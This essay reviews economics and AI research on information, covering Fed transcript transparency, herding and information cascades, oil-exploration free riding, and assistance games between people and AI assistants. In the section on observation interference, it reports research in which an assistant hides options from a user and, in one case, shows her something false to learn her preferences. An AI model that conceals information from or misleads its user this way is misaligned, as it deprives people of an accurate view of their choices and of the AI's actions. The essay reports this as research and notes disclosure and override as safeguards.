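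The table shows how much more newcomers changed after 1993 than colleagues with 20 more years of experience did, as a percentage of the average before 1993.

| Measure | Discussion of the economy | Discussion of policy |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | −6% (not significant) | −34% |
| Questions asked | −3% (not significant) | −52% |
| Similarity to the topics others discussed | −1% to −7% | 0% to +6% (one of three measures significant) |
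| Estimated chance of agreeing with Greenspan | Not measured | +3.5% |

Newcomers brought more data and a wider range of topics to the discussion of the economy. In the discussion of policy, they spoke less often, asked fewer questions and kept to a narrower range of topics.

The evidence on members' agreement with Greenspan is weaker than the evidence on how they spoke. The program estimated agreement from the topics each member discussed, using earlier readings of the transcripts as a guide. When Hansen and colleagues used those readings directly, the difference between newcomers and veterans was not statistically significant.

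The evidence about preparation is also open to doubt. The researchers repeated the analysis as though the change had happened in October 1990. Newcomers' use of numbers in the discussion of the economy rose by a similar amount relative to veterans', though the estimate was too imprecise to rule out chance. In the discussion of policy, newcomers' use of numbers fell relative to veterans' in this test, so the increase there after 1993 is more convincing.

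To weigh the gain against the loss, Hansen and colleagues measured whether the topics a member raised predicted what others would discuss later. After 1993, newcomers' influence on what Greenspan discussed at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 per cent relative to veterans', depending on the measure. They conclude that better preparation did at least as much good as conformity did harm. This is plausible, but members can take up a topic without making a better decision, and the measure can't distinguish useful information from a change in what people find worth mentioning.

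Iaryczower and colleagues address decisions more directly and reach a favourable conclusion through different reasoning. They think preparation matters little at the Fed because members have large staffs to do the research. In their model, members differ in how well informed they are, how much they care about reputation, and whether they lean towards high or low interest rates. Each wants outsiders to believe she always knows which policy is right. The researchers estimated these differences from members' recommendations under secrecy and under publication.

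They found that publication made recommendations more accurate overall. It helped in recessions and did some harm in booms. The main reason is that a member who usually favours high rates looks less expert if she recommends them regardless of the evidence, so she moderates her bias when outsiders can see her recommendations. Prat's model leaves out this benefit because its expert has no bias to hide.

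Part of the agreement between members comes from seeing the same economy, and would exist even if nobody cared about reputation. After removing that part, the researchers estimated that publication made governors conform more but presidents conform less.

The model infers the correct interest rate at each meeting from economic forecasts and the pattern of members' recommendations, because no record shows what it was. The model could therefore count an error that the whole committee shared as a correct decision. The study is good evidence that less disagreement needn't mean worse policy, but weaker evidence that policy improved.

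In a laboratory, researchers can fix the right answer in advance and change only what observers see. Fehrler and Hughes (2018) ran an experiment on transparency, and Hansen and colleagues cite it as evidence of conformity. The experiment supports the basic mechanism, but it can't show how much conformity matters at the Fed, where members also prepare for weeks and have long-held policy views.

### When the employer should promise not to look

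Despite Good's theorem about free information, an employer can be worse off for seeing an expert's decisions, because the expert chooses differently when she knows the employer will look. In the fund example, an investor asks to see the holdings to learn which managers recognised the boom, but finds that they all bought shares.

The investor would do better to promise in advance to look only at returns. But once a manager has trusted the promise and followed her own signal, the investor gains by breaking it. If the investor checked the holdings, she could tell that a manager who held bonds in a boom was certainly not able, whereas the poor return alone would leave a one-in-three chance that the manager was able. Prat points out that the temptation to look is greatest where looking most damages the expert's behaviour. An employer therefore needs some way to bind herself, such as a law or a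 contract.

Courts and governments have defended secrecy on similar grounds. In its 1974 ruling on Richard Nixon's White House tapes, the US Supreme Court reasoned that people who expect publicity may speak less candidly, out of concern for appearances. Prat also notes that the thirty or more countries with open-government codes at the time all allowed some secrecy while officials were still making a decision. His model supports such a delay, because it is safer to show observers a decision when they are more likely to know its result. The Fed publishes its transcripts after five years, when readers have had time to see what happened to the economy.

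The Bank of England has also looked for a compromise between openness and genuine deliberation. *Why Too Much Transparency is a Bad Thing* (Schonhardt-Bailey, 2014) describes a review of the Bank's practices in which Kevin Warsh, a former Fed governor, tried to balance the two. The Bank has since begun to publish transcripts of part of its meetings.

When the Fed released its old transcripts, outsiders could read debates whose participants had thought they were speaking in private. The Fed could produce such a record only once, because everyone who has spoken at a meeting since then has known that outsiders will eventually read the transcript.

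## Acting first when others will copy

The Fed's newcomers had reason to conform because outsiders would judge them. People can also conform when nobody is judging them, because those who chose earlier probably knew something they don't. *Information Cascades and Social Learning* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and colleagues, 2021) cites a study of transplant queues in which patients refused good kidneys because earlier patients had refused them.

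Employers adjust a worker's pay in response to her education, so she has a selfish reason to consider what it reveals. A patient who refuses a kidney has no such reason, because what the next patient infers from her refusal doesn't affect her, although a stranger may miss a transplant because of it.

### How a herd starts

Abhijit Banerjee and, separately, Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published models of this in 1992. In a simple version, one of two restaurants, A and B, is better, and either is equally likely to be. Ann, Bob, Carol, Dan and many others choose in turn, and each wants only to eat at the better restaurant. Each has a private signal that is right 70 per cent of the time and can see what earlier people chose, but not their signals.

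Ann follows her signal. If Bob's signal agrees with her choice, he makes the same choice. If it disagrees, the two signals cancel out and he tosses a coin.

Suppose A is better. Ann chooses it with probability 0.7, and if she does, Bob also chooses it with probability 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. So they are both right with probability 0.7 × 0.85 = 0.595. They are both wrong with probability 0.3 × (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.195, and they choose differently with probability 0.21.

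If Ann and Bob both choose A, the chance that A is better is 0.595/(0.595 + 0.195), or 75.3 per cent. A signal for B would lower Carol's estimate only to 56.7 per cent, so she chooses A whatever her signal. Dan can work this out, so he learns nothing from her choice. He is in the same position she was in, and he chooses A too. After a thousand people have chosen A, the evidence for it is still only what Ann and Bob provided. Economists call this an information cascade.

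If Ann and Bob choose differently, their signals cancel out and Carol is in the same position as Ann was. A herd therefore forms eventually, and about a quarter of herds are wrong. If people could see all the earlier signals, those late in the sequence would almost certainly be right. Seeing only the earlier choices raises their chances of being right from 70 per cent to 75.

A herd is also fragile because it is based on so little evidence. A newspaper review no more reliable than one person's signal could be enough to make the next diner take her own signal into account.

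A slightly better-informed leader can make things worse. If everyone knows that Ann is right 71 per cent of the time, Bob no longer flips a coin when they disagree. He copies her, as does everyone after him, and they are right 71 per cent of the time instead of 75. Bikhchandani and colleagues mention an old remedy. According to the Talmud, the judges of the Sanhedrin, the ancient Hebrew high court, voted from most junior to most senior, so that junior judges voted before they knew their seniors' views.

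### The price of informing others

Suppose Ann and Bob have chosen A and Carol's signal points to B. She has a 56.7 per cent chance of being right if she copies them and a 43.3 per cent chance if she follows her signal, so following it lowers her chance by about 13 percentage points. But if Dan knows that she followed it, he too puts the chance of A at 56.7 per cent before consulting his own signal. That is close enough to even that he will choose whichever option his signal favours, and he will be right 70 per cent of the time.

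The table shows each person's chance of being right when Carol's signal favors B and everyone after her simply does what seems best for themselves.

| Person | If Carol follows the others | If Carol obeys her signal |
|---|---|---|
| Carol | 56.7% | 43.3% |
| Dan | 56.7% | 70.0% |
| The person after Dan | 56.7% | 72.8% |
| The person after that | 56.7% | 75.6% |
| Someone much later | 56.7% | 77.1% |

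Dan gains exactly what Carol loses, and those after him gain more. If she cares about Dan as much as herself, and at all about anyone after him, she should follow her own signal. Even if she counts each person only half as much as the one before, their combined gains outweigh her loss.

Bob can also help later diners without lowering his own chance of being right. When his signal conflicts with Ann's choice, the two restaurants are equally likely to be the better one, so he could follow his signal. If he and everyone else in a tie did this, 84 per cent of herds would be right instead of 75. Bikhchandani and colleagues describe overconfident people who unintentionally help others in this way because they overestimate the accuracy of their own signals. But two matching choices would then be stronger evidence, so Carol would lower her chance of being right by 40 percentage points, instead of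 13, if she followed a conflicting signal.

People who didn't yet know their place in the line would want a rule that produced more information. Suppose 100 people will choose. With ordinary herding, about 75 of them are right on average. If the first 19 instead chose without seeing anyone else's choice, and the rest followed the majority of those 19, about 92 would be right. Each of the 19 would reduce her own chance of being right by at most five percentage points. Banerjee proposed a similar remedy, hiding earlier choices from the first people in line. Like the sealed envelope, this removes the need for commitment, because people can't copy choices they haven't seen.

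Without such an arrangement, Carol's sacrifice may not help anyone, because it is useful only if others know that people like her make such sacrifices. Dan sees Carol choose B, but he can't see why. If he expects people in her position to follow the crowd, he may think she chose B by mistake, and then she has lost 13 points without helping him. Tian (2016), in *Essays in Informational Economics*, shows that a herd can persist for this reason even among people who all care about those who come later. If everybody treats choices made during a herd as uninformative, an unselfish person can do no better than choose what looks best for herself.

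### Leaning against the crowd

Smith, Sørensen and Tian (2021), in *Informational Herding, Optimal Experimentation, and Contrarianism*, asked what a planner would have people do if he cared about everyone in the line, but less about those further back. The planner sees people's choices but not their signals, and can only give each person a rule for turning her signal into a choice.

They found that herds should still form, but less readily as the planner gives more weight to later people. At some point the crowd is so likely to be right that another honest signal isn't worth the mistakes it would cause. They also found that, for many common kinds of signal, people should lean against the more popular choice before any herd forms, choosing it only if they are noticeably more than 50 per cent confident in it. This second result requires signals that vary smoothly in strength, so it doesn't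 strictly cover the restaurant example, where all signals are equally strong. In that example, the planner has people obey their signals for longer.

An example in Tian's thesis shows why leaning helps. A professor and a student each judge whether H or L is true, and each gets a private signal. A signal on its own can justify any level of confidence in H from 0 to 100 per cent, and if H and L are equally likely, so are all these levels. The student sees which one the professor picks, but not how confident she was.

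Suppose everyone starts out 80 per cent confident in H. If the professor picks whatever she thinks more likely, she picks H about 90 per cent of the time, and the student learns little from that choice. To help the student most, she should pick H only if she is more than 67 per cent confident in it after seeing her signal. She then picks L 20 per cent of the time instead of about 10, and her choice of H becomes better evidence.

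The student's chance of being right rises from 86.8 per cent to 87.2, while the professor's falls from 84 to 82.2. In the example she cares only about the student. If she cared equally about herself, it would take more than five such students to justify leaning that far. But a slight lean is worth it even for one student, because a professor who is almost evenly divided between H and L loses almost nothing by picking either.

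The planner can get selfish people to behave this way with payments that depend only on what each person chose, what the next person chose and what everyone believed beforehand. Smith and colleagues show that the best scheme rewards people whose successor copies them, and Tian compares it to academia rewarding authors for citations. The reward has to vary, because a flat bonus for being copied would encourage people to join the crowd, whose members are the most likely to be copied.

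A choice between two restaurants can't convey how confident a diner is. Tian shows that a planner may therefore want people to use an option that is worse than another in every circumstance. If restaurant A also offered its meal with an inferior dessert, diners who chose A despite doubts could order that version. Later diners would then learn of the doubts, and the only loss would be a worse dessert.

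Adding options doesn't always help, though. In an example from Bikhchandani and colleagues, people with the same 70 per cent signals choose a number, and their loss is the square of its distance from the truth, which is 0 or 1. If they can choose only 0 or 1, Ann follows her signal and loses 0.3 on average. If they can also choose one half, she chooses it whatever her signal, because she then loses only 0.25. Her choice reveals nothing, so everyone after her also chooses one half. If people could choose any number between 0 and 1, Ann would choose 0.7 or 0.3, and everyone would learn her signal.

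### Herds in the laboratory

Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt tested the restaurant model with urns in *Information Cascades in the Laboratory* (1997). The experimenters used one of two urns in each round. Each participant privately saw one ball drawn from it, and participants then guessed in turn which urn it was. In the basic design, a ball indicated the correct urn two-thirds of the time. Herds formed in 41 of the 56 rounds in which earlier guesses gave people good reason to ignore their own ball.

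Later experiments showed that people herd less than is good for them. *Do We Follow Others When We Should?* (Weizsäcker, 2010) pooled 13 of them. The average participant went against her own signal only if the odds that it was wrong were more than 2 to 1, whereas someone maximizing her earnings would do so whenever it was more likely wrong than right. Most people failed to follow others when that was the best choice.

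In *Do We Follow Others when We Should?*, a comment on Weizsäcker's paper, Ziegelmeyer, March and Krügel (2012) objected that he had estimated signal quality from the results, even though the participants knew the true figures. They recalculated with the true figures and largely the same data (30,683 decisions by 2,948 people) and found that the bias remained but was smaller.

| When following others was best | Weizsäcker | Ziegelmeyer and colleagues |
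|---|---|---|
| Share who followed | 44% | 60% |
| Chance that the others were right at which half of people followed | 68% | 61% |

The smaller estimate is more convincing, because Weizsäcker's method sometimes implied that even the first person in line should go against her own signal, which can't be right. By the newer figures, people earned 87 per cent of what they could have earned when copying others was best, and 93 per cent when relying on their own signal was best.

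When her signal conflicts with Ann and Bob's choice, Carol thinks there is a 56.7 per cent chance that they are right. This is below both thresholds in the table, so a typical participant in her place would act on her own signal, giving up a little of her expected earnings to the benefit of everyone after her. If Bob always acted on his signal in a tie instead of tossing a coin, Carol would put the chance at 70 per cent, and a typical participant would copy Ann and Bob.

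People supply some of the information that a planner would want from them, but probably not out of generosity. They may overrate their own signals or doubt that earlier participants reasoned well. A bias that makes each person's decisions slightly worse can still leave the group better informed.

### Waiting for the neighbour's well

In the restaurant model, each person chooses a restaurant when their turn comes. If people can also decide when to act, they may wait for somebody else to go first, and then information arrives late or not at all.

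Suppose two firms hold neighbouring drilling areas. Either both areas contain oil or neither does, with equal chance. A well costs 4 and oil is worth 10, so a firm that drills now gains 0.5 × 10 − 4 = 1 on average. If it waits a year while its neighbour drills, it pays for a well only if there is oil. Its average gain is then 0.5 × 6 = 3, or 2.7 if a payoff next year counts 90 per cent as much as one today.

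Each firm would rather go second. In the equilibrium in which both follow the same policy, each has only about a 5.6 per cent chance of drilling in any year, and on average more than eight years pass before either drills. The delay cancels the whole value of the information, so each firm's expected gain is 1, the same as if it could learn nothing from its neighbour. If they had agreed that one would drill at once, their combined expected gain would have been 3.7 instead of 2.

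Hodgson (2024), in *Information Externalities, Free Riding, and Optimal Exploration in the UK Oil Industry*, estimated the cost of such waiting in the northern North Sea from 1964 to 1990. The government licensed firms to drill in blocks of about 22 by 18 kilometres. An exploration well cost $36 million on average in 2015 prices, and about one in five found oil. A successful well improved prospects up to two blocks away. Firms could keep results confidential for about five years, but news leaked through shared employees, contractors and investors. Hodgson estimated that firms behaved as if they saw 64 per cent of rivals' results before publication.

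Firms were more likely to explore a block if they also held more of the blocks around it. Waiting for neighbours to drill would explain this, but firms may also have sought more licences where they expected to find oil. So Hodgson checked what happened after the government gave other firms new licences nearby, and found that exploration fell.

To estimate how much the waiting cost, Hodgson modeled the firms' decisions and simulated them under different conditions. Surplus in the table is oil revenue minus exploration and production costs, without discounting for time.

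| Simulation | Blocks developed | Surplus, billions of 2015 dollars |
|---|---|---|
| Firms behave as estimated | 34 | 42.4 |
| Firms have no reason to wait for others | 56 | 64.5 |
| Firms see all results, but don't expect to | 39 | 52.3 |
| Firms see all results, and expect to | 37 | 39.8 |
| Firms share results and maximize their joint profit | 89 | 81.6 |

In Hodgson's model, removing firms' reason to wait brings exploration forward by about a year and a half and raises surplus by $22.1 billion, or 52 per cent. Hodgson got this result by having each firm believe that its rivals would never drill again or reveal anything, while it still learned from them as before. The figure therefore measures the harm done by waiting, but no regulator could achieve the full gain, because firms would notice their rivals drilling. The model also predicts fewer developed blocks than there really were, so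 the percentage is probably a better guide than the dollar figure.

If firms see every result, they waste fewer wells on poor areas but have more reason to let others drill first. In the table, the incentive to wait outweighs the benefit of better information once firms expect to see everything. Yet when Hodgson simulates an end to confidentiality as a government policy, surplus rises by 28 per cent. The two results are hard to reconcile, since every firm sees every result in both simulations. The evidence that waiting is costly is therefore stronger than the evidence about how long results should stay secret. Giving each firm adjacent blocks may be a safer remedy, because each would learn more from its own wells. Hodgson estimates that this would raise surplus by 4 per cent.

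Firms could also pay each other to drill. Hendricks and Kovenock (1989), in *Asymmetric Information, Information Externalities, and Efficiency*, found that bargaining over the information can cure underinvestment if it is clear who owns it. Bargaining doesn't cure too much drilling in areas that firms think are promising, because firms have reason to hide what they already know.

### When the first to act can learn from the others

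Carol never chooses again, so she can't benefit from what Dan does. If the same people keep choosing, someone might accept a loss today to learn more from the others' later choices.

*Strategic Observational Learning* (Migrow, 2023) studies two people who repeatedly choose whether to bet for or against the same thing. Each has one private signal and sees the other's bets, but neither learns how the bets turned out until the end. Migrow found that if their signals are equally good and neither side of the bet is favoured at the start, it is an equilibrium for both to choose whatever looks best at the moment rather than experiment, however patient they are.

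They can do this because they lose nothing by it in the long run. As long as they disagree, each learns more about how strong the other's signal is, until one of them switches to the other's bet. Once they agree, they make the same bet they would have made if they had shown each other their signals.

If one player has better signals than the other and the game has no final round, the two may agree while there is still something to learn. A player who is almost undecided can then make the bet that looks slightly worse, lose almost nothing, and expect to learn something useful later. Always choosing what looks best at the moment is therefore no longer an equilibrium. This player deviates for her own benefit, whereas Carol would have to do it for others. Migrow's results cover only two players, so they don't show what a leader with thousands of followers should do.

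### When the signals may be worthless

In the cases so far, everyone knows how good the signals are. In Huang (2026), *Learning About Informativeness*, all the signals might be pure noise, as when diners rely on fake reviews. If the signals are informative, there is no limit to how strong they can be, so someone eventually gets one strong enough to overturn any wrong herd, and in the end everyone chooses correctly.

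If A and B start out equally likely to be the better restaurant, people act as though their signals are informative even when they suspect the signals are noise. They lose nothing by doing so, because if the signals are noise, either restaurant is an equally good guess. Whether an onlooker can eventually discover the truth depends on how often noise produces extreme signals.

Suppose informative signals follow a bell curve with a variance of 1, centred on +1 if A is better and −1 if B is. Noise follows a bell curve centred on 0. If the noise has a variance above 1, it keeps producing signals strong enough to break any consensus, so people switch back and forth for ever, and an onlooker can conclude that they know nothing. If its variance is below 1, extreme signals are rare and people can settle on one restaurant for good. An onlooker can't distinguish this consensus from one based on real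 knowledge. Even if the signals are informative and everyone ends up at the better restaurant, people can't become certain that they chose well.

The result also depends on the even odds. If everyone starts out thinking that A is more likely to be better, they choose A whatever their signals once they are convinced enough that the signals are noise. From then on, nobody can learn from their choices whether the signals were any good. A diner who kept following her own signal would give the others evidence about the restaurants and about whether such signals are worth following, but she would have no selfish reason to do it.

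## Acting so that a partner can learn

A diner who breaks with a herd gives up some of her own expected payoff to inform strangers. Partners who share a payoff don't face that conflict, because both gain when one acts in a way that helps the other understand the task. The one acting still has to judge how much direct payoff to give up for the lesson, and whether the other will understand it. Much of the research on this concerns people and AI systems, since an AI system often has to infer what its user wants from what she does.

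### A goal that only one partner knows

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) defined what researchers now call an assistance game. A person and a machine act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which depends on the person's goal. She knows her goal, while the machine starts with only a prior over possible goals and observes her actions. Her goal is therefore her type, and both receive more reward if the machine infers it correctly.

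Suppose a delivery robot watches a person walk across a grid with two rows of three squares. The top middle square is grass and the others are paved. She starts at the bottom left and has to reach the bottom right, either in two steps along the bottom row or in four steps over the top, across the grass. She knows whether the grass on the site is open to walkers or newly seeded. If it is seeded, each crossing does damage equivalent to 10 steps. The robot assigns equal probability to the two possibilities. It will later make five deliveries elsewhere on the site, each of which would be four steps shorter if it crossed the grass.

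The direct route is best for her own trip whether or not the grass is open, so if she always takes it, the robot learns nothing about the grass. Crossing the grass would save the robot four steps but do damage worth 5 on average, so it goes around. If the grass is in fact open, going around wastes 20 steps. If she instead walks over the top whenever the grass is open, she takes two extra steps and saves the robot those 20.

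The robot can learn from the detour even if it doesn't expect her to be teaching. Suppose it assumes that she cares only about her own trip and sometimes makes mistakes, but makes larger ones less often. It expects her to take the detour 20 per cent of the time if the grass is open and 1 per cent of the time if it is seeded. Seeing the detour then raises its estimate of the chance that the grass is open from 50 to 95 per cent, and it crosses. If it assumed she never made mistakes, it couldn't interpret the detour. In simulations, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues likewise found that teaching worked best when the machine expected people to be good at the task but not perfect.

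The person doesn't need to commit to her policy. When partners receive the same payoff, the pair of policies that earns the most on average is always an equilibrium, because if either partner could gain by changing policy, both would gain, and the pair wouldn't have been the best. But each partner may follow half of a different good pair. The machine may then misread her, since what it should infer depends on her whole policy, as *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) points out.

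### Why an expert may not be the best teacher

Machines often learn from demonstrations on the assumption that the demonstrator is an expert, meaning someone who does whatever earns the most on her own turn. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that acting like such an expert can be the wrong way to teach, even if the machine learns on that assumption.

In one example, a person values a paperclip at $\theta$ and a staple at $1-\theta$, and the machine initially assigns equal probability to every value of $\theta$ from 0 to 1. The person makes two items. The machine watches, then makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. An expert makes two of whichever item she prefers, and makes one of each only if she is exactly indifferent. A machine that expects this will respond to two staples by making 90 more.

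Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49. If she makes two staples, they are worth 1.02 and the machine's 90 staples are worth 45.9, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each, they are worth 1, and the machine takes her to be indifferent and makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 and gains 4.1. The same reasoning applies whenever

$$51>92\max(\theta,1-\theta),\qquad\text{or}\qquad \frac{41}{92}<\theta<\frac{51}{92}.$$

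This covers about 11 per cent of the possible preferences, and the average gain within that range is 2.5. Across all preferences, teaching raises the total only from 69 to about 69.3, because a machine that misjudges her does real harm only when she is nearly indifferent. The proof shows that expert demonstrations can do worse than teaching, but not that the difference is usually large.

The researchers also simulated demonstrations on a grid for 500 randomly chosen goals. In one case, the expert went straight to the best area and stayed there, while the teacher also visited a second good area, so the machine learned about both. Teaching led to better results on every measure. In *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018) found that the best policy in a simulated kitchen sometimes has the person wait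 instead of picking up an ingredient. Waiting does nothing for the meal directly, but picking up an ingredient would be more likely to mislead the robot about the recipe.

### Showing and doing

The demonstrators in these studies were programs. *Showing versus Doing* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2016) tested whether people also change their actions to teach. In the first experiment, 60 people recruited online moved through a grid with three possible goals. One group earned a bonus for reaching the right goal, while the other group's bonus depended on how well a partner did after seeing their moves.

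For two of the goals, one route made the destination clear earlier than the others. People demonstrating the task used that route in an average of 1.82 of 3 trials, compared with 1.05 for people only doing it.

In the second experiment, another 60 people crossed grids of coloured tiles. Each of three colours was either safe or lost them 2 points, which makes eight combinations, and participants knew which colours were safe. Both groups earned points for their own trips. The showing group also expected to earn the points a second person would score in a different grid after watching them.

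The group that was showing made more use of the safe colours. Once they had reached a coloured tile, 87 per cent of their visits were to coloured tiles, against 82 per cent in the other group. They also revisited squares more often, 1.38 times on average against 0.10, and often looped between safe colours as if for emphasis. A standard learning program that assumed people were only doing the task worked out the tiles' values better from the showing group's routes.

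The two groups earned about the same from their own trips, since extra steps on safe tiles carried no penalty. The experiments are good evidence that people teach through their actions when doing so barely reduces their direct payoff, but they didn't measure how much of that payoff people would give up to teach.

People also taught in ways that the researchers' model had not predicted. It predicted no difference between the groups for the third goal, but people who were showing swerved more often on the way. The researchers suggest that this was meant to signal a direct move towards the goal, but a watcher could easily take it for indecision. Ho, Cushman and colleagues argue that such pauses and repetitions carry their special meaning only if both sides understand that the demonstrator is trying to convey something.

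### A learner who wrongly expects a lesson

*Literal or Pedagogic Human?* (Milli and Dragan, 2019) examines what happens when that understanding is missing. Its example also involves grass, but the two routes are equally short. When the grass is open, a person who is teaching always crosses it, while a person who isn't teaching picks a route at random. Neither crosses seeded grass.

Suppose the robot gains 6 by crossing open grass and loses 2 by crossing seeded grass, and she has stayed on the pavement. A robot that takes her behaviour literally, assuming she isn't teaching, lowers its estimate of the chance that the grass is open from one half to one third. Crossing is still worth 0.67 on average, so it crosses. A robot that assumes she is teaching concludes that the grass is certainly seeded and stays off. The table shows each robot's average payoff when the grass is initially equally likely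 to be open or seeded.

| | Robot takes her literally | Robot expects a lesson |
|---|---|---|
| She is teaching | 2 | 3 |
| She isn't teaching | 2 | 1.5 |

Milli and Dragan proved that the same order holds in every game with a shared payoff. Let $H_0$ be a person who isn't teaching and $R_0$ the robot's best reply to her. Let $H_1$ be a person who teaches in order to do better with $R_0$, and $R_1$ the best reply to $H_1$. If $U$ is the shared payoff, then

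$$U(H_0,R_1)\le U(H_0,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_0)\le U(H_1,R_1).$$

The first and last inequalities hold because each robot is the best reply to the kind of person it is designed for. The middle one holds because a person who changes her behaviour to suit $R_0$ does at least as well with it as she did before. So a robot that fails to recognise that a person is teaching it never does worse than one that assumes she is teaching when she isn't.

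Milli and Dragan conclude that the literal robot is the safer choice. But the ranking doesn't determine which robot does better on average, because that also depends on what share of people teach. In the example, the robot that expects a lesson does better if more than a third of people teach.

The evidence from real people favours the literal robot more strongly than the theorem does. Milli and Dragan tested both robots on the routes from the coloured-tile experiment. As predicted, the robot that expected a lesson did worse with people who weren't teaching than the literal robot did with people who were. But it also did slightly worse than the literal robot with people who *were* teaching. That difference was not statistically significant, but the theory had predicted a clear advantage for the robot that expected a lesson. It did have that advantage when the researchers simulated people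 who taught exactly according to the model.

One reason is that the model of teaching fit better than the model of doing for only 70 per cent of the people in the teaching group. In simulations with this mixture, the accuracy of the robot that expected to be taught fell to 90 per cent, while the literal robot's accuracy barely changed. This drop doesn't explain the whole shortfall, so people must also have departed from the model in other ways.

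Giving the robot a model that predicted people's moves more accurately didn't help. Inferring a goal depends on how much more likely a move is under one goal than under another, and a model can predict most moves well while getting that comparison wrong.

Newer assistants also depend on an accurate model of the user. *AssistanceZero* (2025) describes an assistant that helps a person build a structure in the video game Minecraft without being told what the structure is. It predicts the person's actions and the payoffs, then searches for a good plan. It was much more effective than assistants trained with a standard method. The paper proposes a similar approach for language models, instead of training on users' ratings of single answers. The assistant's advantage in practice will depend partly on how well its model of people matches its actual users.

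Partners can avoid some guesswork by agreeing on a code beforehand. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) gives methods for a person and an assistant to both learn good policies over $T$ rounds. The benchmark is about 63 per cent of the best payoff the two could reach together. Without a code, their total shortfall from this benchmark grows roughly as $T^{3/4}$. If they start with a shared code that links the person's actions to the assistant's policies, it grows only as $\sqrt T$. Ignoring constants, the average shortfall per round after 10,000 rounds would be 0.1 without the code and 0.01 with it.

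### Hiding options to show which ones work

An assistant may also know something that its user doesn't. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) asked in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that shares its user's goal exactly would ever have reason to hide information from her.

In the main example, a user wants to install software that has ten versions. Only some are available, and only some of those work with the rest of her system. She asks an assistant for a list of the available versions. The assistant can see which versions work, but it can only remove entries from the list before she sees it. Both get a reward of 1 if she installs a version that works and 0 otherwise.

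Suppose a user can install any of four versions, and only one works. With the full list, she has a one in four chance of choosing it. If the assistant removes the other three, she installs the only version she sees, and it works, whether or not she knows that the assistant removed anything.

When the assistant's policy is to remove exactly the versions that don't work, she can learn from the short list which version works, which she couldn't learn from the full list. This depends on the policy, because removing entries by itself destroys information. Anyone with the full list could produce the short one, but not the reverse. If the assistant had removed three entries at random, the remaining one would still have only a one in four chance of working.

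Emmons and colleagues proved that, to get the highest payoff for itself and the person it helps, an assistant may have to take individual actions that hide things from her. But it never has to follow a policy that leaves her less informed than another policy with the same direct effects would. This result extends the theorem that free information can't hurt a lone agent to partners who share a payoff.

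If the assistant can talk to her, it doesn't need to hide anything in this example, because it can show her the full list and tell her which version works. The general proof uses the same idea. The assistant reports everything it has seen and doesn't interfere with her observations. She can then work out what it would have hidden and make the same choice she would have made with that information hidden, so they do no worse.

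The proof assumes that communication takes no time or effort and that the user understands the message. Emmons and colleagues expect neither to hold reliably in practice, since messages take time to read and people sometimes misunderstand them. A short list of versions may then be the better message. But the user can't tell from the list alone whether the assistant left out versions for her benefit or for some other reason. The researchers suggest that assistants could disclose when they have hidden something and let the user override that choice.

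They found two further reasons for an assistant to hide things, one of which is to learn what the user wants. Suppose she cares a lot about whether a computer is built for graphics work and only a little about the brand of its main processor. If she has to choose between two ordinary machines of different brands, her choice reveals only the minor preference. If the assistant makes one of them look like a graphics machine, it can learn the major preference and use it in later choices for her. This is harder to defend than shortening a list, because she sees something false. The assistant no longer has this reason to mislead her if she can state her preference.

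The other reason is that people make mistakes. Suppose one of two settings is worth 0 and the other is worth either 1 or 7, with equal chance. A full manual gives the exact values, while a summary identifies only the better setting, which is worth 4 on average. In a common model of human error, people choose wrongly more often when the options are close in value. By that model, people average 3.93 with the summary and 3.86 with the manual. Telling them more wouldn't help, because the problem is how they use information. But the summary's advantage is small and depends on the model of error, since people who read the manual may just as well take more care.

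### Training agents without private conventions

A convention gives an action a meaning beyond its direct effect, and it helps only partners who share it. *Off-Belief Learning* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2021) introduced a method of the same name for training agents that begin without any conventions.

Agents that train together can learn signals that a new partner misreads. In one small game, Alice sees whether a hidden pet is a cat or a dog. She can switch on a light, give up 5 points to remove a screen so that Bob sees the pet too, or end the game with 1 point. If she doesn't end it, Bob can quit for 0.5 points or name the pet, which gains them 10 points if he is right and loses them 10 if he is wrong. Agents that train together learn to use the light and score 10. But the light means "cat" in some pairs and "dog" in others, so an Alice and a Bob from different pairs are wrong about half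 the time and average roughly 0. Agents trained by off-belief learning remove the screen and score 5, whether or not they know their partner.

With this method, an agent chooses the action that would be best if some fixed policy had produced all the actions so far and everyone will act well from now on. At the first level, the fixed policy is to act at random, so the agent infers nothing about a partner's private information from the partner's choice of action. The agent still learns any facts that the action uncovers, such as which pet is behind the screen. It also plans for partners who will use facts in the same way, which is why Alice finds it worth paying to remove the screen.

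Researchers can then repeat the training, with the new agent interpreting past actions as if the first-level policy had chosen them. This second-level agent assumes that its partner shares useful facts and avoids bad moves, and it reasons from that assumption. Hu and colleagues proved that, for a given starting policy, each level has only one solution, so agents trained separately should arrive at the same conventions.

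The method was tested in Hanabi, a cooperative card game. Players see their partners' cards but not their own, and together they build five coloured piles, each from 1 to 5. On each turn, a player can play a card, discard one, or spend a token on a hint, which identifies every card of one colour or number in a partner's hand. Three failed plays lose the game, and the highest score is 25. A hint of "green" literally means only that a card is green, but if partners hint only at cards that are ready to play, it also means "play this".

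The table gives average scores for two players. Agents in the first row trained only with copies of themselves. Other-Play is an earlier method that prevents agents from relying on arbitrary labels, such as which colour is which. The last column is for a program trained to imitate people's games.

| Training method | With itself | With a separately trained agent of the same kind | With the imitation of people |
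|---|---|---|---|
| Self-play | 23.97 | 2.52 | 0.83 |
| Other-Play | 24.14 | 21.77 | 8.55 |
| Off-belief learning, level 1 | 20.92 | 20.85 | 13.56 |
| Off-belief learning, level 2 | 23.41 | 23.24 | 16.03 |
| Off-belief learning, level 4 | 24.10 | 23.76 | 16.76 |

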